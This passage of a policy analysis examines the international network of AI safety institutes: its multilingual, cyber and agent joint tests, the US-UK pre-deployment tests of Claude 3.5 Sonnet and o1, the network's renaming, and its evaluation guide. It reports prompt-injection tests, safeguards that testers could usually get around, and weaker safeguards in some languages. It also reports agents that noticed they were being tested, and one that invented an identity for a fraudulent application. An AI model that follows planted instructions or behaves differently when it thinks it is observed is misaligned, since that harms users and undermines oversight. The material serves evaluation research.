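The UK institute tested Mistral Large on a benchmark that France had developed for its own use and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK team ran each Cybench task ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 samples. It also ran 13,000 French prompts ten times each, for a total of 130,000.

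On the Singaporean institute's web page, footnote numbers run into these totals, so 800 appears as "8004" and 130,000 as "130,0005". The members announced that they had tested over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts, but that figure counts each French prompt ten times.

Japan used Cybench to compare the model's performance in Japanese and English. The members' summary gives no success rate for either benchmark, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model hacked better or worse in another language.

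The two versions of the summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), list different areas in which tests need to work across languages. The version on the Singaporean website lists cybersecurity, "chemical and biological capabilities" and software research, while the PDF for the Paris summit lists only cybersecurity. If the web version was the earlier draft, somebody removed the reference to weapons. A member may have objected to it, or an editor may have cut it because nobody had tested those capabilities. Several other sentences also differ, which makes routine editing more likely.

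### Agents and three ways to pass

For the third test, members gave agents simulated tools and watched how they used them. They tested for fraud and for leaks of sensitive information, such as passwords and bank details, in nine languages. Members dropped Cantonese and Malay from the previous list and added Hindi. Each language had 156 tasks, divided about equally between the two risks. That makes 1,404 in all, although UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the total at about 1,500. Most of the tasks came from existing benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore adapted these for Hindi, for instance by replacing the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money.

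The tasks came in three kinds, each with its own idea of safe behavior:

| Situation | Example | How an agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmful | Find a fake passport | It refuses outright |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a malicious instruction | A file tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | It ignores or refuses the instruction |
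| The user's request is harmless but risky | Post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | It completes the task safely or asks for clarification |

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, reported an average pass rate of about 46% for Model A, a large closed model, and 23% for Model B, a smaller open-weight one. The two models' combined pass rate in English was about 40%. Model A did best in English, at about 57%, and Model B did best in French, at about 35%. In the second test, the best result for any combination of model and risk had been about 99%.

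Agents could fail without doing anything dangerous, so a 40% pass rate does not mean that they acted dangerously 60% of the time. In the third situation, an agent also failed if it could not operate its tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in a failure of this kind. An agent that refused a harmless request failed too. The French team found a single pass rate "extremely difficult to interpret" for this reason and recommended looking at each situation separately. In Hindi, for example, Model B passed 31% of the malicious requests but only 11% of the tasks with a malicious instruction in a file or on a web page.

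Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. Model B scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, because its tools failed more often in that language. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

The agents occasionally remarked that the test was not real. One agent, asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, did so and then advised using "such simulations responsibly". It may or may not have refused in a real office. Such remarks were rare in English, with at least two from Model A and five from Model B, but members concluded that future tests needed more realistic tools.

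With 156 tasks for each language and model, a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks. Translation added noise, since members sometimes translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool. No language was consistently safer than the others across models and risks.

Two judges graded the agents this time. Their verdicts differed from those of human graders on about 23% and 28% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. In one task, the user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges rated the request harmless. Agents are probably harder to grade than single answers, since a judge has to follow a long series of actions. But after the second test, the members had moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet, so human graders were less likely to copy them. Some of the apparent decline in agreement may come from this better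 method.

### More tokens, few more solutions

In the cyber part, the UK, EU and Australian teams tested two more models, E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 tasks of the Intercode benchmark. The models could run commands and write programs. With the teams' standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else the teams varied.

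One question was how large a token budget an agent needs. If testers stop an agent too early, they may underestimate what it can do. This seemed to happen with Model E, which ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts with a budget of 2.5 million.

The teams doubled the token budget to 5 million for Model E on both benchmarks and for Model F on Intercode. They then used the completed runs to calculate how many would have succeeded under smaller budgets. Both models had mostly stopped improving before 1 million tokens, and the extra 2.5 million produced almost no further solutions. Model E mostly repeated itself. In 55% of its attempts, at least one reasoning step was nearly the same as the one before. Model F hit its limit less often because it tended to give up, which it did in about 40% of its failed runs.

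The advice was to set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. That point may be much higher for a more capable model, so the result does not justify a limit of 1 million tokens when testing a frontier model, where too low a limit could hide a dangerous ability.

The teams also tried different temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is. Two separate analyses found that higher temperatures hurt Model E and made little difference to Model F. But in their recommendations, Seah and colleagues named Model F as the one that got worse, and UK AISI did the same in its summary, probably because they swapped the letters.

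As in the pilot, some failures came from the test itself. The prompt for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of it.

### Who took part

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the pilot, with input from other members. Vij and colleagues list participants from the other nine members, but none from the United States, for the language part of the second test. The United States did contribute input and analysis to the cyber part.

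The US institute took no part in the third test, for which Seah and colleagues list the same nine members. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* credits ten countries. That number fits the second test if the US contribution counts, but it doesn't fit the third. The members do not appear to have explained the absence, which came during a wider change in US policy. The nine still ran Cybench with code published by the US institute, which by then had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

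By then the other members no longer needed the United States to run a large test. The EU AI Office, which had lacked a lead scientist in late 2024, helped run the cyber evaluations, as did Australia, which had not announced an institute. Australia's researchers came from its national science agency, a university and three smaller organizations, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Lack of staff is a good explanation for the modest agenda of November 2024, but a weaker one for the choice of risks eight months later.

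### Whether the tests avoided severe risks

None of the three tests covered chemical or biological weapons or a model escaping human control, the two severe risks that ministers from all ten members had described in Seoul. The cybersecurity part of the third test came closest, but the members used practice puzzles, and the models failed most of the difficult ones. The members named or described five models in the first two tests and the cybersecurity part of the third. Four were not chosen as the most capable systems available, and all were models that members could run without a developer's cooperation.

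One reply is that members had to learn how to test before they could test for anything serious. The pilot supports this, because it exposed errors in school arithmetic, where they could do much less harm than in a test of weapons knowledge. Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on GSM8K, when the correct score was 96.2%. If a government required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 93% on a weapons test, the same errors would have let the model avoid them.

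The members also used what they had learned. They agreed on prompts and software before the second cyber test, which made the results quicker to review, and they added a second judge for the third test. This is good evidence that the early exercises were worth doing, but weaker evidence that weapons testing had to wait. Some problems arise only in tests for severe risks, such as the need for graders who are chemists with security clearances.

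Another reply is that the language results also matter for severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) argues this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for serious cyberattacks. Not all attackers work in English, and one who does can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards. The Forum cited the second joint test as evidence. By the Japanese team's figures, an attacker facing the weaker model would have been more than twice as likely to succeed in Japanese as in English.

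This is a strong argument for testing safeguards in many languages, but it does not make the second test a test of weapons risk. The Forum recommended measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model. A model that breaks its rules but replies in gibberish provides no uplift. The members instead measured whether responses were acceptable, and in the languages where models were least fluent, an unacceptable answer may have been little use to anyone.

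The Forum's brief also helps explain why the members could not simply add weapons questions to their list. Export controls may restrict who can see such questions, and every additional translator or translation service could leak dangerous details. Canada had translated its prompts with Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel, and the members published their test data on GitHub. Those methods were reasonable for questions about trademarks, but questions about nerve agents would have required secure systems for sharing the results and vetted translators who understood chemistry.

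Jailbreaks with invented passwords avoid much of this difficulty, because they test the same weakness without using dangerous information. Secrecy would not have prevented the members from building on these tests, for example by trying stronger models or more elaborate attacks in more languages. The members continued to study malicious instructions in the third test, but the harms at stake were fraud and leaks.

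The pilot covered no harms, the second test covered crime, privacy and cybersecurity, and the third covered fraud, leaks and cybersecurity again. The tests became harder to run, but the harms did not become steadily more severe. This fits a plan to learn the method first only if a later test was going to cover more severe risks.

No fourth joint test appears to be public as of October 2026, fifteen months after the third. The United States rejoined the technical discussions, and NIST (2026) reported that CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, where they discussed best practices for automated evaluations.

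## Tests of severe risks outside the network

In the autumn of 2024, the US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then unreleased, for skills that could help someone misuse biology or break into computers. The network's other eight members took no part. The two institutes published the results on 19 November, the day before the San Francisco meeting opened. During the same period, they were also helping Singapore measure how well Llama 3.1 did school arithmetic.

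### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They ran their tests separately, compared methods and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that their staff first tried the model on practice tasks, looked for faults in the test that might have held it back, fixed them and then ran the full set. For the hacking and programming tasks, they put the model in a sealed-off virtual computer. At each step, the model received the task and a record of its earlier steps, proposed a command and received the output. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

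In December the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, without the safeguards part. The table compares each model with the best of the other models the institutes ran.

| Tasks | Institute | Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (Cybench) | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
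| Improving a machine-learning model, public tasks | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering, private tasks | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning, private tasks | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the UK institute's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The scale goes up to well-resourced nation states, but the institute had only two tasks at expert level and none above it. This range was enough to test models that still failed most of the apprentice tasks.

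The o1 model did best on Cybench, solving 18 of the 40 challenges in at least one of ten attempts, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. On the other tests, o1 was roughly level with the other models or behind them, though NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* cautions that the early version had trouble using tools and that a better-tuned version might score higher.

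The scores were less stable than the table suggests. The 46% in the last column is the upgraded Sonnet's score on apprentice tasks, but the same model had scored 36% a month earlier. A revised agent or a changed set of tasks could explain the 10-point difference, but it is as large as o1's lead on Cybench. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also report two apprentice scores for o1, 46% in one list and 36% in the detailed results.

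For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in most categories. When the testers gave Sonnet bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The same software also improved o1's results. The UK institute also tested both models but did not publish its biology findings.

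Both institutes found that they could usually get around the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested. They cautioned against reading their results as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release.

### A taskforce of US agencies

In its fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, NIST listed four results from the network and then a fifth item, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US institute chaired both the network and the taskforce. The taskforce's other founding members were all American: the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Security Agency joined through Defense, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) through Homeland Security, and ten national laboratories through Energy.

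The tests were to cover nuclear and radiological, chemical and biological, and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's agencies would build new tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. One stated aim, maintaining American leadership in AI, is hard to pursue jointly with nine other governments.

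In the o1 test a month later, specialists from the National Security Agency and CISA read transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and judged how difficult and realistic the challenges were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

By May 2026, TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed distributing findings to the US national security community among its goals, but did not mention the network.

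### What ten governments would have to share

An institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a login alone is not enough. The US agreements described in NIST's slides give staff privileged access and let both sides exchange results in confidence. They also waive the terms of service, so that testers can attack the model without breaking a contract. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. A leaked login could therefore give a criminal a more dangerous model than the public one.

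The US institute, now called CAISI, has announced agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If each of the network's ten members needed a separate agreement with each developer, they would have to negotiate 50. Each developer could instead sign one agreement covering all ten members, but it would then have to trust the least secure of them.

A test about building a weapon needs an answer key, which may be as useful to an attacker as the model being tested. Even a score alone can help an attacker by showing which model knows the most. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments, where a partner without security-cleared staff could not take part.

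Keeping tasks private can also keep them out of training data. A model that has been trained on the solution to a task may pass without having the skill. Partly for this reason, the UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges itself or had outside experts write them. Each additional government that receives the tasks makes it slightly more likely that they will leak into training data.

Time was another obstacle. Both institutes had limited time with each model before its release, and said that longer tests would have supported firmer conclusions. In the network's pilot, three teams had spent two months on public benchmarks. Ten teams could hardly have agreed on prompts, translations and scoring before a company's launch date, even if nothing had been secret.

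### Access in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the UK institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities through its own pre-deployment tests. It was also the only foreign government body that NIST named among CAISI's partners in March 2026.

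Even this partnership did not guarantee access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let the British institute test their new models. The White House had reportedly asked them to wait until the US government had tested the models itself. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the UK institute said Anthropic had told it that no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, one of the company's newest models.

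On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* presented this as a change in US policy. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan did not list all the models. When asked how long the arrangement would last, he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology could not be sure.

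This episode is evidence that the US government could restrict tests by its closest partner. A joint programme with eight more governments would have been at least as vulnerable to such restrictions. But the restriction came under a different president, almost two years after the network chose its topics, so it does little to explain why the members left weapons out in 2024.

That October, the United Kingdom and Canada made a narrower agreement between themselves, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They planned to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance where appropriate, hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and explore coordinated evaluations. This gave Canada a possible route to material that the United Kingdom could not easily give Kenya or Singapore, which are outside the alliance.

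### A pair that chose office work

Singapore and South Korea also worked as a pair, but on mistakes that an AI assistant might make in an ordinary office. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, published in June 2026, their institutes gave agents 12 tasks in which nobody was trying to steal data. For example, an agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included an internal remark about suing the other company, and only the agent's own side should have received it.

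The two institutes each wrote six tasks and ran all 12 in their own test environments. Each gave three agents ten attempts per task, for a total of 720 attempts. One language model both played the user and graded the agents against a checklist of 5 to 15 points per task. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the attempts.

Between 15.0% and 58.3% of attempts were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, task set and test environment. The agents usually met 80% or more of the individual safety points, but a single mistake disqualified an attempt. For example, an agent that met each of ten points 93% of the time, with independent errors, would meet all ten only 48% of the time.

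Agents could complete a task correctly and still reveal confidential information. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded details of the supplier. In Singapore's environment, two of the agents handled the order correctly in every attempt, but every attempt also included a safety failure. In a refund task, an agent told a customer about the company's confidential risk flags and then recorded that it had kept them private.

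The institutes had also improved on the network's agent test, in which an incompetent agent could look safe. They scored correctness and safety separately and excluded a safety point if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked anything. They tracked how often this happened, so that a high safety score from an agent that had barely started would not mislead anyone.

Even two teams found it hard to reproduce each other's results. On Singapore's six tasks, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of attempts in Singapore's environment and 35.0% in South Korea's. Both teams used the same model, tasks and grading criteria, but the tools and the way the agent communicated with its simulated user differed. The teams could examine these differences in detail because they had only two pipelines to compare, which is a good reason to work in pairs even when the tests involve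 no secret information.

The network had not rejected the subject, either. Its members had tested leaks of sensitive information the year before, and the two institutes cited that test as their reason for looking more closely. Their pairing therefore provides little support for the lowest-common-denominator argument, and it shows that members may pair up for reasons other than secrecy.

### Secrecy or disagreement

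Secrecy is a very good explanation for why the network did not test Sonnet or o1 before release. Developers controlled access to the models, the UK institute withheld its biology findings, and US security agencies held some of the expertise. The network would have faced the same obstacles even if all ten governments had ranked weapons risks first.

It is a much weaker explanation for why the network did no biology testing. The US institute tested both models with LAB-Bench, whose public version contained 1,967 questions, and published the scores. The network could have run the same questions on Llama 3.1 without a developer's permission. A lack of staff was not an obvious obstacle, since Singapore ran several thousand prompts on two models for the second joint test. The network did use the US institute's other main public test, Cybench, so its members had no general objection to borrowing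 from the bilateral work.

Members could now test a model fairly close to the frontier without a company's or the White House's consent. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. For cyber risks, this makes it less convincing to argue that public questions and freely available models were too weak to reveal anything important about severe risks.

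Written work needs even less access. On the day of Narayan's announcement, the UK institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its public account of the practices it thinks developers most urgently need as risks emerge during development. Some work on severe risks is plainly safe to publish, but the network does not appear to have published a comparable paper. This is what one would expect if a member objected to the subject rather than to the release of secrets.

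The absence of these tests from the network's joint work does not show that any member objected to them. The United Kingdom and the United States may have seen no benefit in repeating through a committee what they already did together. The UK's AI Safety Institute had agreed to work interoperably with its US counterpart before the network existed. Other members may have been content to leave tests of weapons risks to those two countries. In that case, the gap reflects a division of labor rather than a concession by any member.

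Secrecy can also produce a lowest-common-denominator result. The US institute published biology scores, while the British one withheld its own. If ten members had to agree on what to release, the one most cautious about disclosure could have kept biology out of a joint report, even if all ten considered it the most important subject.

A record of who objected to what would distinguish between these explanations. For example, only one version of the second joint test's summary mentions chemical and biological capabilities. If a member cut this reference to avoid promising work that would require classified material, that would support the secrecy explanation, whereas cutting it because the member thought the network should not deal with weapons would support the lowest-common-denominator argument.

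Future partnerships could also help show whether secrecy or differing priorities is the main obstacle. If it is secrecy, members are likely to work on severe risks with close security partners, as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada do. If it is priorities, willing members are likely to cooperate even without close security ties, using public material that the ten members will not take up as a group. A joint British and Japanese test of open-weight models with public biology questions would be good evidence that priorities are the obstacle, especially if the network had first failed to agree to their proposal for it.

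## The change of name and the turn to evaluation method, 2025 and 2026

In November 2024, the network's members were preparing for the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. The European Commission expected them to discuss how to expand their joint tests before the summit. The eventual aim was "complementary testing among network members", which presumably meant dividing the work between institutes. In Paris, the members announced their second joint test. But the governments behind the first two institutes were changing their approach, and by the end of 2025 both institutes and the network had dropped "safety" from their names.

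### Two institutes change their names

The British government declined to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. On 14 February, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

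Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Fraud and child sexual abuse already harm people, so the government had not simply adopted the frontier-risk framing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

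The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Security work usually assumes an attacker, but biased hiring software can harm thousands of applicants without one. Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His claim fits the institute's first published results better than its 2023 plans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had promised to deal with harms from bias through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so.

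The government still counted loss of control among its concerns after the change of name. In a written statement on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Some journalists thought the government had given up more than it had. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic to help transform*, presented the change as the end of the country's focus on safety, and Computing reported that the institute would no longer concentrate on "the risks of AI".

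The US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement called the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", CIO Dive reported. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

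The word "demonstrable" matters because nobody has yet observed a catastrophic loss of control. Lutnick did not list loss of control as an example, although his phrase "such as" allows for it. The center stayed inside NIST and became the government's main contact for companies that wanted to test or study commercial AI (NIST, 2025).

Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) argued that the United States had moved from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported both a greater focus on the potential of commercial AI and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

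MacKenzie's page better describes CAISI's domestic work, since CAISI kept testing unreleased models for severe risks. Carvao's interpretation better fits how the United States acted in the network, because in July 2025 it neither supported the research agenda on synthetic content nor took part in the joint test of agents.

The two governments still agreed that their renamed institutes should work on chemical weapons, biological threats and cyberattacks. A loss of interest in these risks therefore cannot explain why the network later concentrated on evaluation methods.

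### Five months without a chair

The United States had chaired the network since its first meeting. After Paris, the chair remained undecided until July 2025, according to slides by the Korea AI Safety Institute. The slides list this next to the new US administration and the UK institute's new name, but do not give either as the cause.

The members kept working anyway and ran their third joint test between April and July. The same slides list harmful or biased output across languages and cultures, cybersecurity, and agents as candidate topics. The slides also describe plans for a more systematic approach, with risk priorities and *threat modeling* (working out who might cause harm and how).

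The members chose agents and cybersecurity. They tested agents in nine languages, but for fraud and leaks of sensitive information rather than bias. Bias is one of the few subjects that members are recorded as having considered and not taken up. The United Kingdom had stopped its own institute's work on bias a few months earlier and was helping to lead the test, so the choice fits the lowest-common-denominator argument. But the second test had just covered harmful output in ten languages, and members may have wanted to try something new.

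The network had no agreed chair when it turned to testing agents, and the United States, its former chair, did not join the test. This also weakens the idea that the chair filled the agenda with its own work.

The directors met in Vancouver in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives from nine members, all but Kenya. Attendance is a poor measure of how much a member contributed. Kenya's team had written fraud tasks for the joint test, and Kenya had supported the research agenda. The United States had done neither but sent a representative.

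The Australian department still described the network's mission as advancing AI safety. The head of South Korea's institute later disclosed that some members had opposed a proposed new name that month.

### San Diego and the loss of "safety"

The members agreed on the name in San Diego in early December, during NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. CAISI hosted the meeting, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government said the "re-focus reflects long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, emphasized trust, which the government considered vital to AI adoption and to the jobs and business opportunities it hoped would follow.

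Neither reason explains why the network had to drop "safety" from its name. Rapid progress makes good measurement more urgent, but a concern with safety would too, and testing had been one of the network's tracks from the start. British officials did not use the word "risk" in the announcement. A year earlier, the members had described themselves as organizations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI.

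MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasized the word dropped from the name. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reported a change of mandate as well as name. The official term "re-focus" supports CADE's description, but the members do not appear to have published a new mission statement, so it is hard to tell which of the old aims they gave up.

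A more practical reason is that the old name no longer fitted the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the best-equipped members. If the members chose the new name to suit anyone, it was probably these two. The old name still fitted half the network, since Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all had bodies called AI safety institutes, and Australia had announced its institute only the month before. The new name may also have appealed for its own sake, because a government that wants to promote AI can join a network for measurement without seeming to warn people about the technology.

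### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on after San Diego. In AISI's summary, an evaluator should:

- fix the objective before developing or running an evaluation, and refer to it in the report;
- explain the methods and choices so that others can repeat the work;
- decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set it up accordingly;
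- check the quality of the design and the results, even on a small budget;
- describe each evaluation separately, including any work done to draw out the model's abilities;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and use realistic test conditions;
- consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures.

Several of these points resemble lessons from the joint tests. The first test had shown that a team's work on its prompts can change a score substantially, and the second had shown that safeguards can be weaker outside English. NIST stressed that much of the consensus reflected CAISI's own work and described CAISI as the network's founder, though the office did not take that name until seven months after the founding. The United States helped lead the first test, but the point about languages probably came more from other members.

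The members and company representatives also discussed five questions without settling them:

- Should evaluations use risk models?
- What should evaluators do first when money, people and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should templates for test reports be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, and not just the models inside them?

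The question about risk models mattered most for the network's priorities. Suppose a test finds that a new model writes more convincing scam messages than an older one. A risk model uses that finding to estimate how many more people would be scammed, which the test score alone doesn't show. If criminals send 10,000 messages and 10 people pay, messages that work three times as well would produce 30 victims. But if the criminals can launder money from only 15 victims, the better messages would produce 5 more victims instead of 20. The criminals' access to bank accounts therefore matters as much as the model's prose.

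Writing a risk model requires naming a harm and who would suffer it. If the ten members required a risk model for every evaluation, they would still not have to agree on which harm to prioritize, but a public benchmark with no clear connection to any harm would no longer be enough. Some participants objected that evaluations do not always measure risk. That is a reasonable objection to a general rule, since comparing two models' arithmetic, for example, does not require a risk model.

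A narrower rule could have applied only to tests that evaluators offer as evidence of danger. The members came close to this when they agreed that evaluators who make claims about real-world effects should set out their justifications and uncertainties. But an evaluator could do that without describing step by step how the harm would happen. The EU Code requires companies to give such a description for the most serious risks. The idea was not new to the members, who had planned some threat modeling for the third joint test in 2025.

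The network's members planned to continue the discussion at the India AI Impact Summit later in February, where they hoped to compare their methods with real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. They do not appear to have published any decisions from that meeting. As coordinator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) committed to lead the effort to turn the points of agreement into more detailed guidance. By the middle of 2026, AISI had moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the prime minister.

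### The first guide

The members met again in Seoul in July, with companies and civil-society organizations. At the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice* (2026), its guide to automated tests of language models. The guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organizations have built. The members expected new evaluators to start with automated tests, which are relatively cheap to repeat on many models.

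In a hypothetical example, a bank hires a small firm to find out which of two models answers customers' loan questions more accurately. The firm finds a public benchmark with 200 suitable questions.

The firm first defines what it wants to measure. "Accuracy about loan terms" is better than "helpfulness", which mixes accuracy with politeness. The firm then reads some of the test questions to check that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and considers whether the answers may have been in the models' training data.

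The firm chooses a protocol for asking the questions and grading the answers. It has to grade both models by the same criteria, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the grading. Whether both should get the same prompt depends on the objective. If the bank will use one fixed prompt, the firm should test both models with that prompt. If the bank wants to know the best each model can do, the firm should give each model the prompt that suits it.

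During capability elicitation, the firm tries out prompts and settings on questions kept separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise it might find a prompt that happens to suit only the final questions. The members called this kind of tuning "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". They suggested using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The firm might split 200 questions into 4, 150 and 46.

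If a model gets 37 questions right in a final set of 46, its score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so a rival that gets 40 right might not be better. The members noted that their percentages were a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so a firm with so few questions might do better to find a larger benchmark.

The firm starts with a small run to catch mistakes, then keeps full records of the questions, the answers and the grader's decisions. It reads transcripts as well as average scores, since a model may have looked up the answers online or behaved differently because it recognized a test. A hosting company may also have served a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. The firm can sometimes detect this by comparing its early results with published scores. If another model grades the answers,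 the firm checks a representative sample of its grades against human ones. This check is needed because the models that graded the joint tests were usually too lenient.

All this would improve a test of bank chatbots as much as a test for weapons knowledge. But some choices of method depend on the harm. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 30% of independent attempts. If an evaluator gives it five attempts and counts any success, the model will pass about 83% of the time. If it has to succeed at least three times, it will pass about 16% of the time. The more generous rule suits a test of cyberattack ability, because an attacker can often try again and needs to succeed only once. The stricter rule suits a test of a customer service tool, which has to work consistently.

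The members advised evaluators to choose a statistic that fits their objective, such as a worst-case statistic for risk assessment, but did not advise them on which risks to assess. Cyber misuse was the only severe risk they gave as a possible objective. They mentioned threat models only as one way to show that a benchmark is relevant when it does not directly measure what the evaluator wants to know.

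Much of the guide's content comes from *NIST AI 800-2*, CAISI's draft on automated tests. The members took three design principles from it: make results comparable, keep the conditions realistic and control costs. They also referred readers to it for more detail on almost every step. But the method of splitting the questions came from the UK institute, as did some of the advice on elicitation, which the US draft calls "performance optimisation". Several practical tips came from a Singaporean guide for businesses.

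The shared guide is narrower than its American source. According to NIST, the US draft covers AI agent systems as well as language models, while the members left agents out of theirs and recommended other documents. They also excluded attempts to break safeguards, and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Testing whether a model tends to deceive its operators requires a propensity evaluation, so much of the work on loss of control falls outside the guide.

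Only the first of the network's joint tests fits the guide well. The members may have wanted to master the simpler material first, but by July 2026 they had already spent a year and a half on the harder material.

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the guide to organizations that assess models for governments and businesses. Its summary of the guide's uses mentions no particular risk.

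### What single members wrote

Three members answered some of the open questions in papers of their own, and were more willing than the network to discuss particular harms.

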